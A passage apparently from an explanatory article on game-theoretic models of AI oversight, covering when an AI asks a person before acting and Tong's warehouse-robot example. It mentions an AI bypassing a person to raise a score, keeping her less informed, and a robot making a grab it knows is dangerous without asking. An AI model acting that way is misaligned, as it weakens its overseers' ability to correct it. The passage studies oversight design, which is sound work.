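Communication solves the problem if the AI can tell the person everything it sees, but a little communication may make the AI ask less. In another of the games, the AI sees one of three things, two of which are rare. If it can't send messages, it always asks. If it can choose between two messages, it asks only when it sees one of the rare things, and uses the message to tell the person which. If each rare thing has a 1% chance, the AI then asks in only 2% of cases. With three messages, it can go back to asking every time.

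In these games, asking less produces the best score for both sides, so it is not a fault. Garber and colleagues prove that giving either side more information never lowers the best average score. This is a version of Good's theorem for two agents with the same goal. The researchers add that a score may leave out some of what people care about, and that bypassing a person to raise it would then be a concern.

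The guarantee also depends on the person drawing the right conclusions from the AI's questions. If she ignores what a question implies, more information can leave both of them worse off, and the AI may have a reason to keep her less informed.

The examples are very simple games with only one round, in which asking is free. Garber and colleagues don't know how often such cases arise in the real world. The AI has no goals of its own, so the games can't show whether ignorance would restrain a misaligned AI. They do show that a designer can't assume an AI with less knowledge will consult people more often.

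### Questions that work as warnings

Asking usually has a downside. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the off-switch game to an AI that repeatedly chooses between acting and asking, but neither side has private information. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives both sides private information and includes the downside of asking. The AI knows how good its proposed action is, and the person knows how much she values each outcome.

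Tong's example is a warehouse robot that is about to grab an item from a high shelf at speed. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed, which the operator can't see from the floor. The grab is worth 430 on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance that the shelf is unsound, so she expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would let the robot go ahead if it asked. Asking would lower the payoff by 100 without changing her decision, so the robot doesn't ask. It makes the grab even though it knows the grab is dangerous and has the same goal as the operator.

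The danger disappears if the robot and the operator both understand that the robot asks only when it has seen a hazard. The operator then treats a question as a warning and stops the grab. Tong shows that the operator can also learn this over many rounds, either by seeing how the robot's actions turn out or because the robot keeps asking, even though asking leaves it worse off, until she learns what its questions mean.

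If this robot didn't know about the bracket, it would make the same estimate as the operator and go ahead, and the accident would still happen. A designer worried about manipulation could instead let the robot know everything about shelves and little about the operator. But the robot asks her a question only if it expects her to treat it as a warning, so even this safeguard requires the robot to predict something about how she thinks.
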